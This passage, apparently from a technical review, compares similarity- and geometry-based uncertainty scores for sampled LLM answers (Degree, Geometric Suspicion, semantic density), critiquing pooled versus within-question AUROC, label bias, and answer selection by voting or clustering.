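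Exact ties are the exception, because if all the embeddings are identical, every p-value is 1 and every S is 0. But even a tiny variation in wording is enough to make one member the most suspicious.

Ranking also gives a measure as much influence on S when its values differ only by noise as when it separates the answers clearly. For example, if the usage rarities in a diverse batch all lie between 0.93 and 0.95, the p-values for U still range from 2/21 to 1. Adding standardised values would have the same problem, since standardising also stretches a narrow range. Adding the values in their original units would avoid it, but would require choosing weights for the three measures.

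Losing the magnitude of the scores matters most when comparing answers to different questions. Independent samples from the same prompt are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so before we know which answers are correct, each is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Apart from ties, the rank of a randomly chosen answer therefore has the same distribution for every question, easy or hard.

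A system that flags any answer with a centroid-distance p-value below 0.1 will always flag exactly one answer in a batch of 20 without ties. If all 20 answers are correct, the flagged answer is a false alarm. If 15 are wrong, the system misses at least 14 of them. A cut-off on S is a little more flexible, because the distribution of S also depends on how well the three measures agree. But agreement among the measures isn't the same as agreement among the answers, so it is a poor guide to how hard the question is.

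To reject more answers to hard questions, a system therefore needs either a separate uncertainty estimate for each question or the original distances. Ranks also don't show whether the typical answers in a batch are correct, and when most answers are wrong, the score tends to rate correct answers as more atypical than wrong ones.

### How Phillips and colleagues chose the three measures

Phillips and colleagues tested six candidate measures before settling on three. Besides L, D and U, they tried the volume of the answer's Voronoi cell and two other measures based on archetypes. One was the distance to the nearest archetype,

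min_k ‖x_i − z_k‖,

with short distances counting as suspicious because archetypes lie at the edge of the batch. The other was the entropy of the answer's mixture,

−Σ_k a_ik ln a_ik,

with high values counting as suspicious. An answer that coincides with one archetype has an entropy of 0, and an even mixture of two has an entropy of 0.69.

A pure answer, one that coincides with an archetype, gets the most suspicious possible score from the distance-based archetype measure but the most trustworthy possible score from the entropy-based one. In the running batch with one archetype per city, every answer is pure, so neither measure can distinguish "Paris" from "Marseille".

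Phillips and colleagues compared the candidate measures using the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to be larger than those in another. In batches where at most half of the answers were wrong, all six measures rated wrong answers as significantly more suspicious, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Passing the test is not strong evidence for a measure, because even the two measures that give conflicting results for pure answers passed it. The test combines answers from many batches, and with that much data, even a small difference can be highly significant. The 20 answers to a question also share that question's difficulty, so they provide less evidence than 20 unrelated answers would.

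The results were more informative for batches in which more than half and up to three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The p-value was 0.015 for nearest-neighbour distance, 0.054 for usage rarity, 0.074 for Voronoi volume, about 0.25 for distance to the nearest archetype and 0.29 for mixture entropy. Centroid distance pointed in the wrong direction, but Phillips and colleagues kept it. They describe the p-values for nearest-neighbour distance and usage rarity as 5% or below, although the one for usage rarity is slightly above 5%.

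Usage rarity therefore did only slightly better than Voronoi volume. The measures were also chosen using the same datasets later used to evaluate Geometric Suspicion, so the score may look somewhat better than it would on new data.

### How much the archetypes contribute

Phillips and colleagues ran an ablation on TriviaQA, with 20 answers per question, to see how much the number of archetypes and the number of dimensions matter. The table shows the within-question AUROC of Geometric Suspicion for each setting. The last column uses one more archetype than there are dimensions, the most that can form a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three).

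| Dimensions kept | 3 archetypes | One more archetype than dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.518 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 0.521 | 0.520 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.534 |
| 10 | 0.551 | 0.552 |
| 15 | 0.554 | 0.559 |

All these values are close to chance, but the pattern is fairly clear. Going from 2 to 15 dimensions raises the AUROC by about 0.04. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a few dimensions can't capture enough of the differences in meaning. The number of dimensions affects all three measures because the method calculates each from the reduced embeddings.

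The number of archetypes hardly affects the AUROC. With 15 dimensions, going from 3 archetypes to 16 raises it by 0.005. In a separate experiment, the AUROC was 0.555 with 5 archetypes and 0.556 with 8, 12 or 16. Differences this small could easily be noise, since the standard setting of 15 dimensions and 16 archetypes gave 0.556 in one experiment and 0.559 in another.

Phillips and colleagues explain this by noting that two of the three measures don't use the archetypes. That is probably right, but it also casts doubt on the third measure, usage rarity. Changing K from 3 to 16 can alter usage rarity drastically, as the examples with the hedged answer and "Marseille" show. If usage rarity contributed much to the score, some of these changes should have helped or harmed the results. The effects could have cancelled out across questions, or usage rarity could carry the same information at every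 K, but the simplest explanation is that it adds little to nearest-neighbour distance and centroid distance.

The direct way to find out would be to recalculate the score from L and D alone, but none of the published ablations does this. In the running batch, removing usage rarity would lower the scores to 0, 3.2 and 6.8 without changing their order. In the hedged batch, "Paris" would still score lowest and the hedged answer highest.

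The best evidence for usage rarity is a TriviaQA example from Phillips and colleagues. The batch had several clusters, and the correct answer was neither in the densest part nor closest to the centroid. Geometric Suspicion still selected that answer because it relied on commonly used archetypes. But they picked this example from cases where the method had corrected a mistake, so it doesn't show how often usage rarity improves or worsens the choice.

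The choice of encoder made little difference either. On two medical datasets, Phillips and colleagues replaced their 1.5-billion-parameter encoder with a 22-million-parameter one, and the AUARC changed by less than 0.01 for both language models they tested.

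## How well the scores predict correctness

Lin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.95 for Degree on trivia questions, whereas Phillips and colleagues report AUROCs below 0.56 for Geometric Suspicion in every ablation. Much of this gap arises because Lin and colleagues compared answers to different questions, while Phillips and colleagues compared answers to the same question, which is much harder.

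### What a pooled AUROC rewards

Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right on the easy half of a test's questions and 10% right on the hard half. A score that is 1 for every answer to an easy question and 0 for every answer to a hard one ties all the answers to any one question, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5.

The pooled AUROC compares a randomly drawn correct answer with a randomly drawn wrong one. The correct answer has a 90% chance of coming from an easy question, and the wrong answer has the same chance of coming from a hard one.

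| Where the two answers come from | Probability | Contribution to the AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from an easy question, wrong from a hard one | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Both from easy questions, or both from hard ones (a tie) | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Correct from a hard question, wrong from an easy one | 0.01 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* gives the two-question version of this example, and adding more questions does not change the result.

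Information that distinguishes answers to the same question changes the pooled AUROC surprisingly little. If we add 0.1 to the score of every correct answer, all the ties become correctly ordered pairs, and the pooled AUROC rises to 0.99. If we instead add 0.1 to the score of every wrong answer, the pooled AUROC falls to 0.81. That still looks good, even though every wrong answer now scores higher than every correct answer to the same question, which makes the within-question AUROC 0.

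In a test with 1,000 such questions, only about one in 2,800 correct–wrong pairs compares two answers to the same question. The pooled AUROC is still the right figure for deciding which of a system's many outputs to check.

### Degree against a question-level score

Lin and colleagues tested their scores on 7,983 questions from CoQA, 9,960 from TriviaQA and 3,610 from Natural Questions. They sampled 20 answers per question from LLaMA and OPT (both with 13 billion parameters), LLaMA 2 and gpt-3.5-turbo. They tested several question-level scores as well as Degree and Eccentricity, including one that uses the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian to estimate how many distinct meanings a batch contains.

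That score gives all 20 answers the same value, yet its AUROC across questions was 0.86 for LLaMA on TriviaQA, compared with 0.95 for Degree. So it achieved about four-fifths of Degree's advantage over chance without distinguishing one answer from another.

The table compares the AUARC, in per cent, of the question-level score and Degree. Both use entailment as the similarity function.

| Model (question-level / Degree) | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
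|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 85.0 / 88.9 | 81.3 / 84.6 | 40.4 / 46.5 |
| OPT | 51.5 / 56.1 | 73.5 / 77.8 | 18.2 / 21.3 |
| LLaMA 2 | 93.1 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 89.8 | 63.6 / 63.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 95.2 / 94.9 | 88.8 / 88.0 | 75.2 / 74.7 |

Degree is three to six points better for LLaMA and OPT, almost the same for LLaMA 2, and slightly worse on all three datasets for gpt-3.5-turbo. Only the LLaMA and OPT results support Lin and colleagues' conclusion that answer-level confidence is the more reliable indicator of whether a given answer is correct.

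The likely reason is that the two newer models left little to gain from distinguishing between answers to the same question. Lin and colleagues report the AUARC of a perfect question-level score, which ranks questions by the model's actual accuracy on them, and of a perfect answer-level score, which ranks answers by whether they are correct. On TriviaQA, moving from the first to the second raises AUARC from 87.0 to 91.2 for LLaMA, but only from 99.1 to 99.2 for gpt-3.5-turbo. On Natural Questions, the gain is 10.0 points for LLaMA, 2.6 for LLaMA 2 and 1.3 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

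A small gap means that most questions have answers that are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong. For LLaMA 2, this is partly because its default temperature was 0.6, while the other models used 1. When the gap is small, noise in an answer-level score can easily outweigh the benefit of the extra information.

### Semantic density and the choice of target answers

Qiu and Miikkulainen tested semantic density on seven open models: Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, Mistral-7B, and two versions of Mixtral. They used the same three datasets as Lin and colleagues, plus the science question set SciQ. Semantic density had the highest AUROC in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, and Degree had the highest in the other two.

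The table shows averages over the seven models. Semantic entropy is a question-level score, calculated as the entropy of the batch after grouping equivalent answers. The likelihood is the target answer's length-normalised probability, which doesn't depend on the other answers.

| Average AUROC | CoQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
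| Degree | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood of the target | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Degree is about 0.05 behind semantic density on three datasets and practically equal on Natural Questions, where semantic density leads by at most 0.01. Degree does not use token probabilities, and the beam-search answers used in this comparison put it at a disadvantage.

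Semantic entropy, the question-level score, does much worse in Qiu and Miikkulainen's experiments than in those by Lin and colleagues. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, Lin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90, while Qiu and Miikkulainen report 0.67 for the 13-billion-parameter version. The two groups sampled and labelled answers differently, but the main reason for the gap is probably the choice of targets. Qiu and Miikkulainen generated ten answers per question with diverse beam search and used each distinct answer once as a target.

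Removing repeated answers makes easy and hard questions look more alike. Suppose random sampling gives nine "Paris" and one "Lyon", so 90% of the answers are correct. If each distinct answer counts once, only half are correct. Separating easy questions from hard ones then helps much less in predicting correctness, so most of semantic density's advantage over semantic entropy must come from differences between answers to the same question. This is fairly good evidence that similarity scores can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, even though the AUROC is pooled across questions.

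But the task is also easier than choosing among random samples. A batch from diverse beam search can include improbable answers that sampling would rarely produce. It is easier to tell a common answer such as "Paris" from one of these than from another answer the model gives almost as often. The target's likelihood alone comes within 0.03 of Degree on TriviaQA, which fits this explanation.

Qiu and Miikkulainen checked whether the results depend on how the target was generated. They calculated a separate AUROC for each beam group, from the greedy one to the most diverse, and semantic density did well in all of them. However, each group contributes only one answer per question, so these comparisons are again between answers to different questions.

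### Comparing answers to the same question

Phillips and colleagues tested Geometric Suspicion with GPT-4o Mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B on four datasets:

- TriviaQA: 1,000 questions, chosen so that the model's default answer was wrong on exactly half of them.
- ScienceQA: 400 text-only multiple-choice questions, balanced in the same way for each model.
- MedicalQA: 500 questions from two medical collections.
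- K-QA: 201 questions from real patients, with reference answers that physicians had reviewed.

They sampled 20 answers per question at temperature 1 and ran each experiment three times. GPT-4o labelled the medical answers by comparing them with the references. For TriviaQA, the set-up description gives a word-overlap rule for labelling answers, but the worked examples use labels from a judge model.

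They then kept only the questions whose batch contained both correct and wrong answers, because a within-question AUROC can't be computed without both. The results therefore don't cover questions where the sampled answers were all correct or all wrong.

With 20 answers, Geometric Suspicion had a within-question AUROC of about 0.556 (standard deviation 0.007 over the three runs), so it is probably only slightly better than guessing.

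The same embeddings work much better for scoring questions than for scoring individual answers. Geometric Volume, the question-level score based on the archetypes, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 on TriviaQA, depending on the model. The comparison isn't exact, because Geometric Volume predicts whether the temperature-zero answer is correct and was tested on the unfiltered questions. Still, filtering alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

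Phillips and colleagues don't report the within-question AUROC of Degree or Eccentricity, but they compare both with Geometric Suspicion by AUARC, calculated within each question and then averaged. Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, Geometric Suspicion beat Degree in ten, tied in three and lost in three. The largest difference was 1.4 percentage points and the average was 0.4, and the differences were often smaller than the variation between runs. Degree's within-question AUROC would therefore probably be similar to Geometric Suspicion's.

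Eccentricity did worse than Degree in 14 of the 16 combinations, and by 2.6 points on average across all 16. In contrast, Lin and colleagues found that the two scores were almost equal with entailment. Some of the difference may come from the eigenvalue cutoff, which Phillips and colleagues fixed at 0.7 and Lin and colleagues tuned for each experiment.

### Why the average is so close to chance

A within-question AUROC near 0.5 can mean that a score carries no information about correctness on any question, or that it ranks answers correctly on some questions and in reverse on others.

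If a batch contains only two different answers, one correct and one wrong, vote share orders either all the pairs of a correct and a wrong answer correctly or none of them. The AUROC is 1 if twelve answers are correct and eight are wrong, and 0 if eight are correct and twelve are wrong. The average AUROC over many such batches is therefore the fraction in which the correct answer has the majority, so an average of 0.556 would mean that it has the majority in 55.6% of them.

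The result therefore depends on which questions are in the test. Phillips and colleagues found that when the default answer was wrong, most of the sampled answers were usually wrong too, but about half of these batches contained at least one correct answer. The batches with a correct answer all pass the filter, and most of them have a wrong majority. Balancing the TriviaQA and ScienceQA sets so that half the default answers are wrong increases the number of such batches. On an ordinary set of questions that the model mostly gets right, the same score could have a noticeably higher within-question AUROC.

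Neither Geometric Suspicion's 0.556 nor Degree's 0.95 is a fixed property of the score, but 0.556 is the more relevant figure for picking the correct answer out of a divided batch.

### Newer comparisons

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, from June 2026, compares 24 methods on four models and four dataset settings, with open-ended and multiple-choice questions. No method was best across all models and settings. The methods that did well generally either had the model compare several candidate answers, for example by listing each with a probability, or combined different kinds of evidence.

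This evaluation tests how well the scores show which questions to trust the model on. A good ranking gives higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct, where each answer belongs to a different question. In this evaluation, Degree and Eccentricity are question-level scores. For Degree, the uncertainty is 1 minus the average over the batch. In the running example of six "Paris", three "Lyon" and one "Marseille", the average Degree is 0.46, so the uncertainty is 0.54 whether the final answer is "Paris" or "Marseille".

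Some of the methods it describes do score a particular answer. One rewords the prompt several times and measures how similar the original answer is to the answers the reworded prompts produce, giving more weight to rewordings closer to the original prompt. This is a form of Degree with a more varied batch. Like the usual similarity scores, it needs labelled answers only for testing or for converting its values into probabilities.

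*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses much larger batches and compares answers only within the same question. Its 200 prompts ask about 100 recurring events, such as annual ones, once for 2020 and once for 2022. Ten open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, each answered every prompt 150 times, for a total of 300,000 answers. All ten were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

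Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an admission of not knowing. The analysis excluded the admissions and any prompt with too few correct or too few hallucinated answers, which left about 231,000 answers. For each prompt, it measured the distance between every pair of answer embeddings, then compared the average distance between a correct and a hallucinated answer with the average distance between two answers of the same kind.

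Correct answers were only 13% farther from wrong answers than answers in the same group were from each other, a ratio of 1.13. The ratio ranged from 1.08 for Gemma 2 9B to 1.21 for Yi-1.5 9B. For most prompts, the difference in tightness between the correct and the wrong answers was much larger than with randomly shuffled labels, but the distances overlapped too much to separate the two groups directly.

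### What labels add

The study then used labelled answers to find the direction in embedding space that best separates correct from wrong. This method, Fisher's discriminant, calculates

v = (S + λI)⁻¹ (μ_correct − μ_wrong),

where μ_correct and μ_wrong are the average embeddings of the two groups, S measures how much the answers vary around their own group's average, and λ is a constant that makes the inverse stable. Along this direction, the ratio of distances rose from 1.13 to 7.26.

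That increase is less impressive than it looks, because the embeddings have 384 dimensions and each prompt has at most 150 answers. With more dimensions than answers, some direction nearly always separates any two groups of answers, even if the labels are random. The constant λ limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

The direction is better tested on answers that were not used to find it. With two-thirds of the answers to each prompt labelled, the method classified the remaining third with an average accuracy of 87.2%. The average F1 score, which combines the share of answers placed in a class that belong there with the share of that class the method finds, was 90.7%. The abstract reports F1 scores above 90% across the ten models, but four of them scored lower, with Phi-4 lowest at 84.0%. A trivial method can also get a high F1 score. If three-quarters of the answers belong to the class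 of interest, putting every answer in that class gives an F1 of 86%.

Even so, the result helps explain why atypicality scores predict correctness poorly. The embeddings contain a good deal of information about which answers are correct, but extracting it requires learning a direction in the embedding space from labels for each prompt and model. An answer's distance from the other answers captures only a little of that information.

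The need for labels also limits what the method can do. Accuracy improved quickly up to about 30 labelled answers per prompt and levelled off at 50 to 60. Someone who has labelled 30 answers to a question already knows the correct answer, so the method is mainly a way to label large research datasets with less work.

### How many samples are enough

Larger batches help answer-level scores more than question-level ones, at least for older models. The table shows the AUARC that Lin and colleagues found for the same two scores on LLaMA with different batch sizes.

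| Answers per question | TriviaQA: question-level / Degree | Natural Questions: question-level / Degree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.2 / 85.8 | 39.8 / 40.5 |
| 5 | 85.8 / 87.6 | 41.4 / 44.0 |
| 10 | 85.4 / 88.4 | 40.6 / 45.6 |
| 20 | 85.0 / 88.9 | 40.4 / 46.5 |

Degree is barely better than the question-level score with three answers, but its lead grows to four and six points with twenty. In a batch of three, agreement among the answers depends heavily on the target, so the question-level score already reflects a lot about that answer. As the batch grows, the target affects overall agreement less, and Degree estimates more accurately how common the target's meaning is.

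For gpt-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, both scores improved by a little over two points as the number of sampled answers rose from three to twenty, and Degree never outperformed the other score. The extra samples helped assess each question as a whole but did not help distinguish among its answers.

Semantic density, which doesn't rely on counting repeats, lost little when Qiu and Miikkulainen reduced the number of reference answers from ten to four.

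Within questions, extra samples seem to help very little. Phillips and colleagues drew smaller batches at random from their sets of 20 answers, with these results:

| Answers per question | Within-question AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.540 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.012 |
| 15 | 0.547 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.556 | 0.007 |

Increasing the number of answers from 5 to 20 raises the within-question AUROC by 0.016, which is less than the standard deviation for batches of five. Over the same range, the AUROC of Geometric Volume on TriviaQA rose from 0.705 to 0.752. If sampling noise were the main reason the within-question AUROC is low, four times as many answers should have raised it more.

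### Word-overlap labels

All these figures also depend on the labels. Qiu and Miikkulainen count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference answer is above 0.3, and the rule that Phillips and colleagues describe for TriviaQA uses the same threshold. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If P is the fraction of the answer's words in that sequence and R is the fraction of the reference's words, the F1 version of the score is

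2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "The capital is Paris" has P = 1/4 and R = 1, so it scores 0.40 and counts as correct. "The capital of France is Paris" has P = 1/6 and scores 0.29, so it counts as wrong. With a one-word reference, any correct answer longer than five words counts as wrong.

The opposite mistake happens with long references. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the wrong answer "The capital of France is Lyon" shares five of its six words and scores 0.83.

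Qiu and Miikkulainen repeated their tests with correctness thresholds from 0.1 to 1. Semantic density beat the other methods at every threshold, and its AUROC generally rose as the threshold increased, while most of the others fell. They suggest that its lead could grow with better checks of correctness. But a higher threshold isn't necessarily a better check, because at the strictest setting "The capital is Paris" is marked wrong if the reference is "Paris". This favors answers worded exactly like the reference, which may also be the answers to which the model assigns the highest probability.

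### When the score and the label share a bias

Random mistakes in the labels push the AUROC towards 0.5. If half the answers are correct and each label has the same chance e of being wrong, a score with a true AUROC of A has a measured AUROC of

0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5).

If 12% of the labels were wrong, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.73. Labeling errors can't easily explain the within-question AUROC of 0.556 that Phillips and colleagues found, because 36% of the labels would have to be wrong for a true value of 0.70 to be measured that low.

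But the filter makes label errors more damaging than this formula suggests. If all 20 answers to a question are correct and a judge has a 5% chance of mislabeling each one, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets the wrong label. The batch then passes the filter as if it were mixed, and its AUROC is meaningless. A judge is likely to treat similar answers alike, so the effect should be smaller, but it could still account for some of the near-chance average.

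Labelling mistakes that depend on answer length can instead make a useless score look good. Suppose half the answers are short and half are long, and half of each kind are correct. A score of 1 for short answers and 0 for long ones then has a true AUROC of 0.5. Now suppose the labelling rule marks every long answer as wrong. All the answers labelled correct are short, while two-thirds of those labelled wrong are long, so the measured AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83. With the same labels, a score of 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones would get 0.17.

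Degree with word overlap (in a batch of mostly short answers) and likelihoods without length normalisation both penalise long answers. Evaluating either score against ROUGE-L labels can therefore overstate how well it works, both across and within questions. Comparing only answers of similar length would reduce the problem.

### Judge models

Using a language model as the judge avoids most of these errors, because it can recognise a correct answer in different wording. Lin and colleagues checked 99 of gpt-3.5-turbo's judgements per dataset by hand and found that 98.0% were right for TriviaQA, 95.9% for Natural Questions and 90.9% for CoQA.

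But a judge can make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. In an example from Lin and colleagues, gpt-3.5-turbo was asked when standing for the American national anthem became law. The reference answer was 22 June 1942, but the model answered that no federal law requires it. When the same model judged this answer, it gave it full marks, apparently relying on what it had learned instead of the reference. If a model consistently gives the same mistaken answer and then labels it correct, typical answers will seem more reliable than they are. Using GPT-4o to judge GPT-4o Mini's medical answers carries a similar risk because the two models are closely related.

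In the study of 300,000 answers, two doctoral students labelled a sample of 1,000, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. The students agreed on 94% of the 200 answers that both labelled. Claude's labels matched the final human labels 87.9% of the time.

This makes the classification results harder to interpret. If the human labels are right, even a perfect classifier would match Claude's labels only about 88% of the time. Yet the classifier matched 92.5% of Claude's labels on answers from Yi-1.5 9B. Claude may have made fewer mistakes on that model's answers. Otherwise, the classifier must have learned to reproduce some of Claude's mistakes, which is possible if those mistakes follow a pattern in the wording.

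## Using the score to reject or replace an answer

After sampling and scoring a batch of answers, a system can return the most typical one instead of the model's default answer. It can also decline to answer when the score is poor, or convert the score into a probability that the answer is correct. Replacement compares answers to the same question, which is where the scores are weakest, while the other two uses compare answers to different questions.

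### Returning the most typical answer

With exact match as the similarity function, returning the least atypical answer is the same as majority voting. With graded similarity, it is a form of minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method that *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) traces to Kumar and Byrne (2004). If p(b) is the probability that the model gives answer b, and d(a, b) measures how different two answers are, the risk of answer a is

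R(a) = Σ_b p(b) d(a, b),

and the method returns the answer with the lowest risk. If d = 1 − s, the risk is 1 minus the expected similarity, which is what Degree estimates. Returning the answer with the highest Degree is therefore minimum Bayes risk decoding with the batch as both the list of candidates and the estimate of p.

Majority vote and minimum Bayes risk can disagree when answers are partly similar. In the earlier batch of four "1932", three "1925" and three "the 1920s", majority vote returns "1932", but minimum Bayes risk returns either "1925" or "the 1920s".

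A rule of this kind normally picks one of the samples, but when answers have a simple structure, a program can compute an answer with a lower risk than any of them. Suppose three samples estimate a quantity as 10, 12 and 20, and d is the squared difference. The best sample is 12, with an average squared difference of 22.7, but the mean of the three, 14, has an average of 18.7. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* reports that answers constructed this way did better than the best sample.

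Voting can help a lot even if each sample is only moderately reliable. If a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise, the majority of 21 samples is correct 83% of the time. (At 40%, the majority is correct only 17% of the time.)

### Selection or a lower temperature?

Lin and colleagues tested selection on their full question sets, including questions whose answers were all correct or all wrong. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a random answer and of the answer with the highest Degree among 20, using entailment. The default temperature for these models was 1.

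| Model and dataset | Random, default temperature | Highest Degree, default temperature | Random, temperature 0.5 | Highest Degree, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 61.2 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 77.5 |
| LLaMA, CoQA | 62.5 | 76.5 | 76.3 | 79.9 |
| LLaMA, Natural Questions | 23.6 | 38.6 | 40.7 | 46.7 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, TriviaQA | 87.4 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 88.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, CoQA | 79.8 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
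| gpt-3.5-turbo, Natural Questions | 62.7 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 65.3 |

At the default temperature, selection raises LLaMA's accuracy by 14 or 15 points on every dataset. But taking a single random answer at temperature 0.5 gives about the same accuracy with a twentieth as many samples, so most of the benefit came from undoing the damage of a high temperature. At temperature 0.5, selection raises LLaMA's accuracy by 3 to 6 points. For gpt-3.5-turbo, selection made a noticeable difference only on Natural Questions.

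The similarity function with the best pooled AUROC wasn't the best one for selecting answers. For LLaMA, word overlap selected slightly better answers than entailment on all three datasets, with an accuracy of 40.7% against 38.6% on Natural Questions. Non-contradiction did worse than random selection there, at 20.9%, probably because a vague or irrelevant answer contradicts very little.

### Replacing the default answer

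Phillips and colleagues compare the selected answer with the model's temperature-zero answer, which a system without a batch would normally return. They measure success as the error rate of the temperature-zero answers minus the error rate of the selected answers. The table gives this reduction in percentage points, in the order Geometric Suspicion / Degree / Eccentricity.

| Model | TriviaQA | ScienceQA | MedicalQA | K-QA |
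|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.9 / 7.7 / −1.0 | 6.2 / 5.7 / 4.9 | 8.9 / 7.0 / 2.7 | 15.3 / 15.1 / 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 6.0 / 5.7 / 1.0 | 2.8 / 4.5 / 5.5 | 8.8 / 8.7 / 1.7 | 31.3 / 32.2 / 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.5 / −0.7 / −9.2 | 3.7 / 3.7 / 2.2 | 8.0 / 7.5 / −1.0 | 19.0 / 15.3 / 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.1 / 4.5 / −2.6 | 8.0 / 7.0 / 8.2 | 5.2 / 4.0 / −7.5 | 15.3 / 12.3 / 9.2 |

The reduction averages 9.2 points for Geometric Suspicion, 8.8 for Degree and 3.1 for Eccentricity over the 16 combinations. Geometric Suspicion beats Degree in 11 combinations, but in 15 of the 16 the difference is no larger than the larger of their standard deviations over three runs. The exception is Llama 3.1-8B on TriviaQA, where Degree wins by 2.4 points. So there is little reason to prefer Geometric Suspicion, the more complicated score, for this purpose.

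Phillips and colleagues report that their score reduced error rates for all models and datasets except Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where error rates rose slightly. They attribute the increase to batches with very few correct answers to choose from.

These figures overstate what a user would gain, because the test leaves out questions whose samples were all correct or all wrong, where selection can't change the error rate. If 40% of a system's questions had both correct and wrong samples, and selection lowered the error rate on those by 9 percentage points, the overall error rate would fall by about 3.6 points.

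The 31-point reduction for GPT-3.5-Turbo on K-QA may also overstate how much the score helps. Eccentricity, usually a much weaker score in these tests, achieved a 21-point reduction on the same questions, which suggests that the default answers were unusually poor and that even a random sample would have been an improvement. Phillips and colleagues don't report the accuracy of random samples, so the contribution of the score itself is unknown.

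Phillips and colleagues' ablations show that small changes in within-question AUROC can matter for selection. With embeddings compressed to two dimensions and three archetypes, the AUROC was 0.518 and selection increased the error rate by 2.1 points. With 15 dimensions, the AUROC was only 0.554, but selection reduced the error rate by 6.2 points. The reduction also grew with batch size, from 1.2 points with 5 answers to 3.1 with 10, 3.9 with 15 and 6.8 with 20. They attribute this to the better chance that a larger batch contains a correct answer.

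### Selecting from up to 256 samples

Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) ran a larger test in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*. They sampled 512 responses per prompt at temperature 0.7 and repeatedly drew batches of up to 256 from this pool. The tasks were MATH500 (mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programs, checked with unit tests) and CNN/DailyMail (summaries of news articles).

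The method embeds every response and groups the embeddings by repeatedly merging the closest clusters. It chooses the number of clusters automatically, based on how well separated they are, and returns the response nearest the centroid of the largest cluster. Each response therefore acts as a vote for its cluster. The table shows results for Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The first four rows are accuracy in per cent, and the last two are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with a reference summary.

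| Task and model | Random | 4 samples | 16 samples | 64 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama | 52.8 | 57.6 | 61.9 | 63.8 | 63.9 |
| MATH500, Qwen | 84.5 | 86.7 | 88.7 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| HumanEval, Llama | 66.0 | 67.9 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 83.5 | 86.1 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama | 29.2 | 29.5 | 29.7 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Qwen | 27.8 | 27.9 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 28.2 |

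Selection improved accuracy by 4 to 11 points on mathematics and code, and most of the gain came from the first 16 samples. The effect on summaries was tiny and disappeared for the larger Qwen3-32B. Ontalvilla and colleagues mention gains of up to 17 points on MATH500, but the largest gain in their full results for this method is 12.4, which Llama reached with a different embedding model from the one used for the table. The closest figure is 16.4 points, for a variant that embeds only the final answer.

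Embedding only the final answer works better because embeddings of a whole response also reflect its wording and the order of its reasoning. For mathematics, however, embeddings are unnecessary. With 256 samples from Llama, a majority vote on the extracted answers reached 71.9%, compared with 69.2% for embedded final answers and 63.9% for embedded responses. The embedding method is more useful for tasks such as code and summaries, where responses have no short final answer to count.

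Ontalvilla and colleagues also selected the response nearest the centroid of the whole batch, and the one farthest from it. This directly tests centroid distance as an atypicality score. The table shows the accuracy on MATH500.

| Selected response | Llama, 16 samples | Llama, 256 samples | Qwen, 16 samples | Qwen, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.8 | 52.8 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| From the largest cluster | 61.9 | 63.9 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
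| Nearest the batch centroid | 61.4 | 63.9 | 86.1 | 85.3 |
| Farthest from the batch centroid | 40.1 | 30.0 | 80.0 | 74.7 |

The paper concludes that choosing the nearest response works almost as well as clustering, which is true for Llama but not for Qwen. With 256 samples from Qwen, the nearest response was only 0.9 points better than a random one, while clustering was 5.4 points better.

The farthest response is much worse than a random one for both models. With 256 samples, it lost 23 points for Llama, about twice what the nearest response gained, and 10 points for Qwen, about eleven times the gain. Centroid distance is therefore better at finding bad responses than at choosing good ones, at least on these problems. This may be because the farthest of 256 responses is often a complete failure, such as one that breaks off or repeats itself, while the few responses closest to the centre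 differ little from each other.

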